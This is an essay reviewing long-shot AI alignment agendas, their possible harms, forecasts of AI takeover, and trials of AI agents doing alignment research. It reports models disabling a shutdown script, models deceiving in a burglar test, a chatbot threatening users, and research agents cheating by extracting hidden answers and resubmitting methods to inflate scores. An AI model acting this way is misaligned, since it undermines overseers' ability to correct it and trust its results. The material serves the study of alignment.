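Such arguments are needed because testing can miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it, but if people use the model ten billion times, it will happen about ten times. A mathematical proof that it never happens would be better than testing, but nobody knows how to prove such things about large networks, and ARC doubts that it is possible.

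In 2022 ARC proposed a kind of argument weaker than a proof, based on what it called the presumption of independence. If two events each have a 1% chance, a first guess is that both happen 0.01% of the time. Anyone who finds a reason they tend to occur together can correct that guess, and later arguments can correct it again. For a neural network, a simple version would estimate the average and spread of each neuron's activity, work out what these imply for the next layer, and continue to the output. Because the estimate comes from the network's structure rather than from watching its behaviour, it could in principle assign a probability to a failure nobody has seen.

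The difficult part is deciding which corrections to make, and ARC has not found a general method of doing this for real networks. In 2024 two of its researchers compared two ways of estimating the chance of rare outputs from small language models. Both beat ordinary random testing. But the approach closer to ARC's original idea, which extrapolates from the model's internal activity, did worse than searching for inputs that make the rare output more likely.

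In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, to predict a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. One of its researchers said theoretical progress that year was the fastest since he first worked there in 2022. But the networks that ARC released in 2026 were tiny, so much remains to be done. The commenter who questioned Gao's goal had once hoped that heuristic arguments could make people's explanations of models much more reliable, but became less hopeful because of self-repair and similar effects.

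Unlike most theoretical agendas, this one now has a test that it can clearly fail and that doesn't require AI more capable than people. But the test covers only the intermediate goal. A method that beats sampling on small networks could still need too much compute for large ones, or could estimate averages well but rare disasters badly. Separately from its theory, ARC also had a team for evaluating dangerous abilities, which became METR, an independent organisation whose measurements of what AI agents can do are now widely used.

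### Agent foundations

MIRI started further from existing AI systems. In its 2014 research agenda, it asked what it would mean for a highly capable agent of any design to reason and choose well. Standard theories treat an agent as separate from the world it acts on and able to think for as long as it likes. A real AI is part of the world, has limited time to think, and may have to predict copies of itself or design its own successor. MIRI expected that people confused about these basic points would not build a powerful AI they could trust.

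MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, came in 2016. It concerns the probabilities an agent should give to mathematical statements that it hasn't had time to prove or disprove. MIRI's researchers treated these probabilities as the market prices of contracts that pay $1 if a statement is true. They found an algorithm that sets the prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. These prices have many desirable properties, such as reflecting patterns among statements long before anyone proves the statements. The algorithm is far too slow to run in practice, and nobody has used it to make an AI system safer.

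MIRI also worked on corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues asked how to give an agent a goal without giving it a reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown. They showed that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. The problem has stayed relevant longer than any of the attempted solutions. A decade later, the DeepMind interpretability team studied models that sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. Gemini always complied once the team told it that shutdown came first, so it had apparently been confused about which instruction took priority. This was a much easier problem than the one MIRI had in mind, but MIRI had described the worry long before models could show anything like it.

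In 2017 MIRI began a second programme alongside agent foundations and kept most of the results private. At the end of 2020 Soares reported that this programme had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as MIRI's main effort. Research organisations don't usually admit failure this plainly, but outsiders can't check why the programme failed, because MIRI published so little of the work.

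MIRI's leaders then lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. In January 2024 the organisation announced that it now prioritised policy and public communication, and that it sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more capable than people. Its agent foundations team left later that year, and some members continued the research elsewhere. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book that argues for such a halt.

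MIRI's change of course is stronger evidence about how much time it expected to have than about whether the theory is wrong. An organisation could believe that agent foundations is the right approach, expect it to take thirty years, and sensibly stop if it expects dangerous AI within ten. Supporters can therefore say that nobody has refuted the agenda. But ten years of work by a capable group did not produce a method that AI developers use, and it is hard to name a finding that would have persuaded the group that the approach was mistaken.

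### Self-other overlap

AE Studio set out to find neglected approaches. Its 2023 agenda listed ten ideas. Several relied on brain-computer interfaces, and others involved lobbying governments or helping to start safety businesses. In a footnote, AE Studio calculated that if 100 approaches each have a 1% chance of being crucial, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. By the same arithmetic, the chance for the ten on its list would be just under 10%.

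One of the ten was to work out how kindness and honesty arise in the brain and build something similar into AI. This led to self-other overlap, the best documented result of the programme. In brain scans, people who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more overlap than usual between their responses to their own experiences and to other people's, and people with psychopathic traits show less. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) tested whether increasing a similar overlap in language models made them more honest.

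Their test puts the model in a house with Bob, a burglar. One room holds a cheap object and the other an expensive one, and only the model is told which is which. The model's goal is to steal the expensive object for itself. When Bob asks where that object is, sending him to the wrong room counts as deception.

The researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical sentences for the training. In one, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal the object and the model has to suggest a room to him. They then trained the model to reduce the difference between its internal activity on the two sentences, measured at a single layer. They never rewarded honest answers. Training three models five times each took about 65 minutes on a single chip.

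The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers for each model, listed by parameter count. "Treasure hunt" and "escape room" are related scenarios that the training did not cover. Before training, the models deceived Bob almost every time in both.

| | 7 billion | 27 billion | 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar, when asked to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
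| Burglar, after training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Treasure hunt, after training | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Escape room, after training | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |

These are large effects for an intervention that takes so few resources, and the two bigger models lost only a little general ability. The smallest model barely improved on the treasure hunt, so what it had learned was narrow. An earlier workshop abstract reported a starting rate of 95.2% for that model instead of 73.6%, which suggests that the baseline depends heavily on the test setup.

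It is also uncertain whether the models learned honesty. In all three scenarios, the honest answer is the place the model would choose for itself, so a model that had only learned to give Bob the answer it would give itself would also pass. A version in which Bob asks for the cheap object would help separate the two explanations. Carauleanu and colleagues did test whether the models could still distinguish Bob's beliefs from their own. The two smaller models always did, and the largest did 95% of the time.

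Critics on LessWrong think the problem is more fundamental, because useful AI constantly has to distinguish its own position from other people's. If a person wants coffee, an assistant should bring them one, not get one for itself. Pushing the overlap further could therefore make the AI useless or give it the wrong goals. Another objection is that a sufficiently capable AI might notice the trained habit and decide to undo it. A supporter answered that the method at least changes how the model thinks about others, whereas rewarding good behaviour may only teach it to look good. Carauleanu and colleagues admit that their scenarios are simple, and wanted to test the method next on models that conceal their intentions over long periods.

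AE Studio still takes "many shots on goal", but it now gives a different reason for expecting an idea to last. It argues that AI systems will keep learning after release, and that alignment will survive only if it also makes them more capable. It also sells to the American government. One of its methods, which confines dangerous knowledge to modules that a developer can switch off, has passed the assessment for a Pentagon marketplace, so officials may buy it, though that doesn't mean they have. The programme has shown that a small company can test an odd idea in months for little money, but not yet that any of these ideas works on the hard part of alignment.

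### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposite answers to a question while a person judges who is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's weakest claim, so the argument narrows to a point that the judge can check without understanding the whole subject. In an idealised mathematical version with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle much harder questions than one who hears only a single AI's case.

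Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits that the judge, a simple image classifier, could not see in full. Two AI debaters took turns revealing single pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random.

Two years later researchers at OpenAI described a serious flaw, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a mistake, and the honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. The judge cannot tell this argument from a sound one. Experiments with people had mixed results. In 2022 a group at New York University found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about texts they had no time to read.

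Debate worked better with better debaters. In a 2024 experiment, language models with access to a story debated questions about it before judges who hadn't read it. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks that year and found that it helped most when the debaters had information the judge lacked. The results were less clear when the debaters were simply more capable than the judge, which is the case that matters most for alignment.

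The theory also advanced in 2025, when Irving and two colleagues published a new form of debate that avoids the obfuscated arguments problem under certain assumptions about how stable the arguments are. Arb Research lists at least four other papers on debate from that year, including an outline of a safety case that relies on debate. Irving had by then taken the idea from OpenAI to Google DeepMind and then to the British government's AI Security Institute. The large 2026 grant to his new organisation, Resolution, makes debate one of the best-funded proposals in the field.

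Wentworth used debate as his example of an easy agenda that survives because it produces toy results. The digit experiment fits that description. The later history fits it less well, because debate's own supporters found its worst flaw, published it and spent years trying to repair it. The repair still depends on assumptions nobody has confirmed for large models. A large funder found debate persuasive enough to give Resolution a grant, but that doesn't show debate is closer to success than the other agendas.

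### What so few cases can show

None of these five agendas has solved alignment. That is weak evidence about long shots in general, because five failures would be likely under a wide range of success rates.

| True chance of success per agenda | Chance that all five fail | Failures in a row needed to make that rate implausible |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
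| 50% | 3% | 5 |

The last column uses the common standard that a run of failures should have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Someone who initially considered success rates of 1% and 5% equally likely would, after five failures, give the 1% rate a probability of only 55%. The record counts against anyone who expected most ambitious agendas to work, but supporters of long shots never claimed that most would.

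Even five overstates the number of independent agendas, because Christiano helped to invent debate and then founded ARC, so those two agendas share some of his assumptions. Several of the agendas are also unfinished. MIRI declared one programme a failure and DeepMind's team dropped one goal, but OpenAI, ARC and Resolution are still at work. Nobody can yet test alignment methods on AI far more capable than people, so researchers might not recognise a success.

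By-products make these agendas harder to score. Interpretability researchers have built better audits and monitors that need little compute, MIRI described problems that other people now study, and ARC's evaluation team became METR. Counting these would turn some of the failures into modest successes, but they aren't the payoffs that justified the long shots. A funder who values an agenda for its by-products should compare them with what the same people would have produced by aiming for useful tools from the start, and incremental work has by-products too.

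The agendas' popularity also changed. Interpretability was neglected in 2020, but by 2024 sparse autoencoders, which had the same distant goal, were one of the most fashionable agendas in the field. Work on debate grew over the same years, and work on agent foundations shrank. We therefore can't use the record to judge how neglected agendas perform without specifying a date for each one. On Shlegeris's account, interpretability did most of its damage after it had stopped being neglected.

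These five are also agendas that people remember, mostly because an organisation backed them. Braun planned to list the ambitious directions that had not worked out, but gave up because he felt he couldn't decide whom to include without a much more careful study. The missing entries would mostly be one- or two-person projects that ended quietly, and these most closely resemble the long shots that AE Studio wanted the field to try.

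## Long shots that can do harm

A commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a forum post that recommends giving money the way venture capitalists invest it, objects that an AI safety project can do harm by bringing dangerous AI closer or intensifying competition between AI companies. The argument for long shots leaves out this harm, because it assumes that failed research wastes only the effort that went into it. That assumption suits investing and prospecting better, since a company with limited liability is never worth less than nothing to its shareholders, however much damage it does, and a prospector can't find "a negative amount of gold".

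Suppose an agenda is equally likely to do some amount of good or the same amount of harm. The table gives its average value for different amounts of avoidable harm. In the last column, each unit of harm counts twice, perhaps because nobody can undo it.

| Size of the gain or loss | All harm avoided | Half avoided | None avoided | None avoided, counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
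| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

A wider spread of outcomes helps if people can discard the bad results, makes no difference if gains and losses count equally, and hurts if losses count for more. simon makes the same distinction, and so is more comfortable donating to uncertain health programmes, which may not work but rarely hurt anyone, than to AI safety research or political lobbying.

Making many attempts can add to the problem, because when one success is enough, extra successes add little, while harms from separate projects can add up. Suppose every result below zero counts as real harm for the two hypothetical agendas with normally distributed results. Ten long shots then have an expected best result of 3.1, but together they do 8.0 units of harm on average. Ten steady agendas have an expected best result of 1.8 and do almost no harm. The long shots are better only if people can avoid about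 five-sixths of their harm. Going from ten long shots to twenty raises the expected best result to 3.7 and doubles the expected harm.

Most failed alignment agendas have probably done much less damage than that. Still, AE Studio's figure of a 63% chance that at least one of 100 approaches is crucial leaves out harm. If each approach had an independent 1% chance of doing serious damage, the chance that at least one did would also be 63%.

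### Training on human feedback

The most disputed case of harm from alignment research involves reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that worked. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers the second rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on this at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Before then, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to get a basic method working so that people could move on to harder ones, including debate. OpenAI then used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release in November 2022.

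*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defended the work. Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations, and that its success owed more to a convenient interface and to progress the public hadn't noticed. He also thought companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. He "wildly" guessed that his work at OpenAI had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten, and that it had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

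He also argued that some acceleration now reduces acceleration later, because it prevents "overhangs". If safety researchers avoid an easy improvement, others will make it later, when AI is closer to being dangerous, and progress will then be more abrupt.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed at least half of its effect to RLHF. Christiano estimated that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT would make powerful AI arrive one to four weeks sooner, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka expected much of the new money to go directly towards very powerful AI, and worried that Google and Microsoft had begun to race.

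If RLHF made powerful AI arrive four weeks sooner, a field of 600 people would have about 46 fewer researcher-years to prepare, and sixteen weeks would mean about 185 fewer. This estimate leaves out the harm from extra competitors. It also counts all research time equally, though work done just before powerful AI arrives may be worth more than work done now. But it gives a rough idea of how useful RLHF would have to be to make up for the lost time.

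Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon provided some evidence when it insulted and threatened users in early 2023. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka thought this showed that the alternatives to RLHF did not produce a product companies could sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had probably just trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not.

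The fullest criticism, *What just happened?* (August 2026), by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, disputes that others would have done the same work anyway. At DeepMind, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving helped start the company's first large language model in 2020 and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said of Sparrow, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper built a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". So if OpenAI's safety researchers had not developed RLHF, the people most likely to do so were other safety researchers, some of whom also used the excuse that others would do it anyway.

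The essay also cites an OpenAI experiment in which raters preferred answers from a small model trained with RLHF to those from a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, cautioned that the result probably overstates the benefit, because OpenAI had trained the small model to please its raters.

The essay criticizes the overhang argument most strongly. People who wanted to speed up one part of AI development could always say that something else, such as the supply of chips, would limit progress later. Many safety researchers now expect AI to accelerate its own development even on existing chips. If they are right, earlier progress in software brings that acceleration forward.

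Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how people can oversee very capable AI, agreed in the comments that the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in hindsight. But he thought RLHF was the right first step, because without it as a baseline, researchers could not tell whether debate helped or whether the benefit came only from the human ratings. He also expects almost any real progress in alignment to make AI more commercially useful, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. Evidence that RLHF sped up AI therefore does not by itself show that it did more harm than good. Marks pointed out that today's models could be much worse. For example, they could cause far more damage or reason in ways that nobody can read.

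The essay's author replied that much of this was luck, and that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. But the author became somewhat more sympathetic to the original decision after learning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a frequent critic of the approach, had praised a follow-up paper for measuring how RLHF breaks down when pushed too far. The author conceded that the work may have been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

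Christiano's claim that RLHF mattered little commercially looks weaker than it did in January 2023. His estimate that the acceleration was weeks rather than years is still plausible, and neither side has measured the benefits. The case also complicates the premise about failure, because RLHF was unfashionable at first and whatever harm it did came from its success.

### Which agendas carry the risks

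The risk of speeding up AI comes mostly from popular work, because the methods companies can sell are the ones that improve current models. A commenter on *What just happened?* goes further and argues that companies will fix obvious faults anyway, so safety researchers who fix them sooner only bring the next model closer. Someone replied that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to fix without being alarming enough for the world to pause until it is solved. In that case, earlier fixes could still provide useful experience.

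Theoretical long shots rarely improve products, so they usually carry little risk of speeding up AI capabilities. But a theory that explained how intelligence works could help people build more capable AI as well as align it. Such a discovery is unlikely but could do a lot of damage. MIRI kept its second research programme private partly because of this concern.

False assurance is also a greater danger with methods that developers already use. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that good test results can mislead because alignment research has to show what nobody can make a system do, whereas most AI research has to show what a system can do. The 0.1% of cases that failed are therefore more informative than a score of 99.9%. AE Studio argues that RLHF and refusal training shape a model's behaviour without aligning the underlying model, and that people get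 around the safeguards of new models within hours of release. The company is promoting an alternative, but those quick failures still make it hard to believe that the problem is solved.

Christiano doubted that RLHF would hide deeper problems for long, since researchers can still train models without it, and developers without it would use cruder fixes. A long shot could mislead people more badly. Developers who use several imperfect safeguards expect each to miss something, but they might drop the rest if they came to believe that one was a complete solution, even though nobody can yet test such a solution on AI more capable than people.

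Long shots are probably more likely than popular work to damage the field's credibility, because strange proposals and exaggerated claims are easy to mock. This matters most in politics, where one group's mistake can hurt others. AE Studio's list of ten ideas included lobbying the American government to fund alignment research, and the company acknowledged that a naive attempt could be "highly harmful to AI safety policy". Popular work can damage credibility in a different way. If outsiders conclude that companies use the word "safety" to justify building more powerful models, they may also stop trusting researchers who had nothing to do with it.

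It is mainly large, fashionable agendas that risk drawing people away from better work, as Shlegeris's criticism of interpretability suggests. At OpenAI, several researchers who cared about alignment worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, partly because a model that looks things up might be more honest. According to *What just happened?*, much of ChatGPT's code came from WebGPT. Control research may have had a milder version of this problem. One commenter thinks many newcomers copied Redwood's projects without understanding Redwood's particular reasons for choosing them, and largely wasted their time.

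Successful alignment can also help the wrong people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling a model's behaviour in detail may make catastrophic misuse more likely, because a malicious user could control it too. Whether a given technique does so is an empirical question. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment methods can help censors, but opposes halting the research, because badly aligned AI is dangerous as well. The risk of misuse grows with an agenda's success. Even if a method made any AI reliably obey its owner, its value would depend on who the owners were.

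### Ranking agendas that might backfire

Roman Leventov's *Assessment of AI safety agendas* applied this concern to AE Studio's list. The company had in effect ranked ideas by how neglected they were, how much good they could do and how likely they were to work. Leventov wanted it to add another criterion, how uncertain it was whether success would help or harm. He singled out the proposal to train AI on signals from people's brains, because this might teach an AI to manipulate the signals instead of doing what people want. He also worried about brain-computer interfaces in general, and about interpretability.

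The chance of harm can change how agendas rank. An agenda with a 5% chance of doing 100 units of good is worth 5 on average, more than a dependable agenda worth 3. If it also has a 3% chance of doing 100 units of harm, it is worth only 2, and the dependable agenda is better.

AE Studio replied that it took these risks seriously, and that an agenda whose risks nobody can avoid is not viable. It expected its effect on capabilities to be "relatively negligible", since so many other people were already working to advance AI. It argued that a company with good motives and no need to profit from brain-computer interfaces would develop them more safely than a large technology company. Leventov answered that most of the danger comes from how the wider economy would use the devices, and that their maker can't control this.

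The reply treats harm as a pass-or-fail test, whereas Leventov also wanted it to count when comparing the agendas that pass. The claim about negligible effects is reasonable for a small company whose ideas mostly fail, but it is less reassuring about the ideas that succeed. AE Studio wants alignment methods that also make models more capable, and every AI company would have a reason to use a good one. Such methods might still be worthwhile, because companies adopt safety methods more readily when they don't have to give anything up.

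*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a much stricter rule. A safety fund would pay only for projects whose measured results correlate weakly with models' general capabilities, and the limit would tighten as safety fell further behind. The rule would exclude much of what AE Studio is looking for. It would also be hard to apply to agent foundations, which produces few results measurable on a model.

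Without a measurement, people have to judge their own work. A comment on *A note about differential technological development* warns that researchers can reach almost any conclusion about whether a project helps alignment more than capabilities, because most of the expected benefits haven't happened yet. They will usually want to conclude that their own project is good, so even a rough outside estimate of the harm is worth having.

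### When one funder is enough

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses his mistake to illustrate a general problem. If any one of several people can go ahead with a project alone, whether it happens depends on the person who thinks most highly of it. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that at least one of them badly overrates the project, even if they all want what is best for everyone.

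Let p be the chance that one funder mistakes a harmful project for a good one, and N the number of funders who judge it independently. The chance that at least one of them pays for it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten funders each independently have a 10% chance of mistakenly funding a harmful project, the chance that at least one funds it is 65%. With one funder the chance is 10%, and with twenty it is 88%.

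This is a problem for the advice to fund projects without waiting for consensus, but funders don't have to require a majority instead. Suppose each of the ten funders also has a 40% chance of recognising a good long shot. The table shows what happens if a project needs approval from more than one of them.

| Approvals needed | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 99% |
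| 2 | 26% | 95% |
| 3 | 7% | 83% |
| 6 (a majority) | under 0.1% | 17% |

Requiring a second approval removes more than half of the danger and loses very few good projects, while a majority vote blocks most of the good ones. Karnofsky considers it a bad sign if no expert agrees with the foundation, which is close to requiring a second approval. A second approval adds little if all ten funders rely on the same advisers, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

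Funders who can't consult one another can correct for the curse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each should ask what the project is probably worth if everyone else has turned it down. In their example, projects are worth zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and funders' errors in judging them have the same standard deviation. If there are two funders, each should fund a project only if they estimate its value at above 0.54, and the threshold rises to 1 if there are four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse is mainly a problem for people who don't make such a correction.

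*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues themselves acknowledge that many advances came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. They suggest people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so conformist that a bias towards acting alone did some good. Alignment funders are probably less conformist than those societies, since the largest funder has openly favoured risky grants for years.

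The curse also applies to publishing, because holding back an idea delays it only until someone else who has it publishes. At a retreat in early 2023, Jan Kulveit's alignment group in Prague discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to think before answering. The group chose not to write them up, but other people developed the same ideas anyway. Kulveit says that researchers get almost no credit for such restraint, and that his group had trouble keeping staff and raising money afterward.

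None of this is a reason to withhold money from a theoretical agenda that would probably waste only a few salaries if it failed. If nine funders reject it and a tenth wrongly accepts it, the loss is small. The case for a second approval is much stronger for lobbying, releasing a new training method, or any other irreversible action that one group can take. It will also become stronger if new AI fortunes create many more funders, because each will be able to act alone.

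## Deadlines, and research done by AI

A long-shot agenda has to succeed before the danger arrives. Suppose an agenda has a 5% chance of solving alignment if researchers can work on it for eight years, and achieves nothing if they have less time. If the chance of having eight years is 40%, the agenda's overall chance of success is only 2%. The risk of running out of time lowers the odds much less for a one-year incremental project, because researchers are far more likely to have one year than eight.

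### How much time there may be

Forecasts in late 2026 differ enormously. Paul Christiano, who heads ARC and has just joined OpenAI's board, told an audience in Toronto in November that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He meant that AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge, and that people would have as little hope of stopping them as of stopping the American military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview soon afterwards with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the risk of takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if developers do not slow down.

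Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Others expect a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked two forecasters how likely AI is to improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, put it at about 20%.

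These forecasts concern different events, and none of them is exactly a deadline for alignment research, because people might keep control of superintelligent AI for a while or lose control of weaker AI. The table uses the arrival of superintelligence as the deadline. It assumes that Christiano's one-in-three chance repeats every year and that Erdil's probability rises in a straight line from 20% at the start of 2029 to 50% in 2040. The incremental project adds two percentage points to the chance of a good outcome if it gets the one year it needs.

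| Forecast | Chance of having one year | Chance of having eight years | Value of incremental project | Value of long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Christiano | 67% | 4% | 1.3 points | 0.2 points |
| Based on Erdil | 89% | 64% | 1.8 points | 3.2 points |
| Equal weight on both | 78% | 34% | 1.6 points | 1.7 points |

On Christiano's figures, the incremental project is worth almost seven times as much as the long shot, but on Erdil's it is worth only a little over half as much. Someone who can't choose between the forecasts should slightly prefer the long shot, although nearly all of its value comes from the possibility that Erdil is right. If Christiano is right, the long shot would almost certainly run out of time.

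That changes if one team can do both projects, one after the other. Doing the quick project first is then worth 3.2 points in total, compared with 2.3 for starting with the long shot. The team will at least have finished the quick project if time is short, and a one-year delay does the long shot little harm if time is long. Weitzman's advice to try the long shot first does not apply under a deadline like this.

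The calculation also treats an unfinished agenda as worthless, which understates its value if someone else can finish it. In 2026 the most likely candidate is an AI system.

### Handing a half-finished agenda to machines

Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find the solution while they are rapidly improving. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gives a related reason for having AI do this research: alignment may need a lot of research very quickly, and human researchers are slow and few.

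On this view, people working on a long shot today only need to get it far enough for AI to take over the research, with clear definitions, some early results and a way to tell progress from failure.

How much this helps depends on which parts of the work AI can speed up. Suppose the long shot takes eight years, with six spent on proofs, code and experiments, and two on deciding what to prove and what the results mean. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the whole agenda takes 2.6 years. On Christiano's forecast, its value rises from 0.2 to 1.7 points, which is more than the incremental project's 1.3. If AI can speed up only four of the eight years, the value rises to just 0.8. If AI can speed up all six years of proofs, code and experiments but won't be good enough to do so for another year, the value is 1.2.

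AI would speed up incremental work too, and the same systems could bring the deadline closer by speeding up AI development. Patel expects automated AI research to make so much progress in one year that superintelligence follows soon after. The period when AI is good enough to do alignment research but not yet too capable to control might then last only months.

Mathematics offers the best evidence that such a speed-up is possible. In 2026 AI models disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Resolution, the new organisation with Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, cites this as a dramatic example of recent progress. OpenAI also announced that a model it had not yet released had produced new results on ten major open problems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics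 Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the computation needed to find the solutions would cost customers about $2,000.

Machines can therefore solve problems that defeated people for decades, which is very good news for agendas that consist of hard mathematics. But an open problem on a famous list has a precise statement and an agreed standard for a solution, while alignment theorists are often still looking for the right statement. Even in mathematics, the value of a result is harder to establish than its correctness. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, relies on mathematicians' opinions to rank the problems by significance. Similarly, *Q* (2026), a note on how much AI has accelerated discovery, reports that the rate of finding software vulnerabilities has generally sped up less in the more severe categories.

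Resolution's strategy is to combine theory with automation. Its portfolio will contain theoretical and experimental bets, any of which could fail. Its view of these bets is close to best-shot, since it hopes that success in any one would give people more confidence, before training a superintelligence, that it will be aligned. It also expects partial successes to fill one another's gaps. For example, a theory of how networks learn might show when to intervene during training, while debate could help decide what to change.

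Theory matters to this plan partly because it helps people filter AI-generated ideas. AI agents can generate far more ideas than anyone can read, and Resolution argues that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" when deciding which are promising. Researchers would move between theorems and tests on real models, so a false result would have to pass two different checks.

A proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Resolution seeks theorems showing that a training method, given enough data and training, reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. It does not expect to prove this for neural networks, so each theorem will rest on simplifying assumptions about training. A computer can check every line of such a proof, but this doesn't show whether real training comes close to satisfying the assumptions. For instance, debate might be perfectly safe once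 both debaters have found their best strategies, yet useless if training never leads them to those strategies.

Resolution calls its own theories "toy", suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says that current AI lacks the judgement of the best human researchers. It isn't confident that automation will work in time. The strategy is a reasonable bet for an organisation with plenty of money and little time, but the mathematical results support only the half that consists of proving things.

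### What research agents have managed so far

In April 2026, Anthropic tested AI agents on a real alignment problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A method's score was the share of the performance gap it closed between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents, sharing their findings on a forum, then closed 97% of the gap in five days for about $18,000.

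The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tests that the agents had not used while developing it. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the agents' leading ideas on a much larger Claude model with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The team suspects it applied the idea badly, but it also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

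The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had expected. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On the coding task, some ran the programs to see whether they worked, which defeated the purpose of learning from a weak teacher.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a later Anthropic experiment with stronger protections. It covered ten alignment failures, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. The agents had to submit trained models rather than predictions, and one test for each failure was kept secret. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven failures the researchers covered, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4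 hours on average.

The comparison favored the agents, because their winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Still, giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance.

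Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the plan of having each AI system align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for data to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit, while the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

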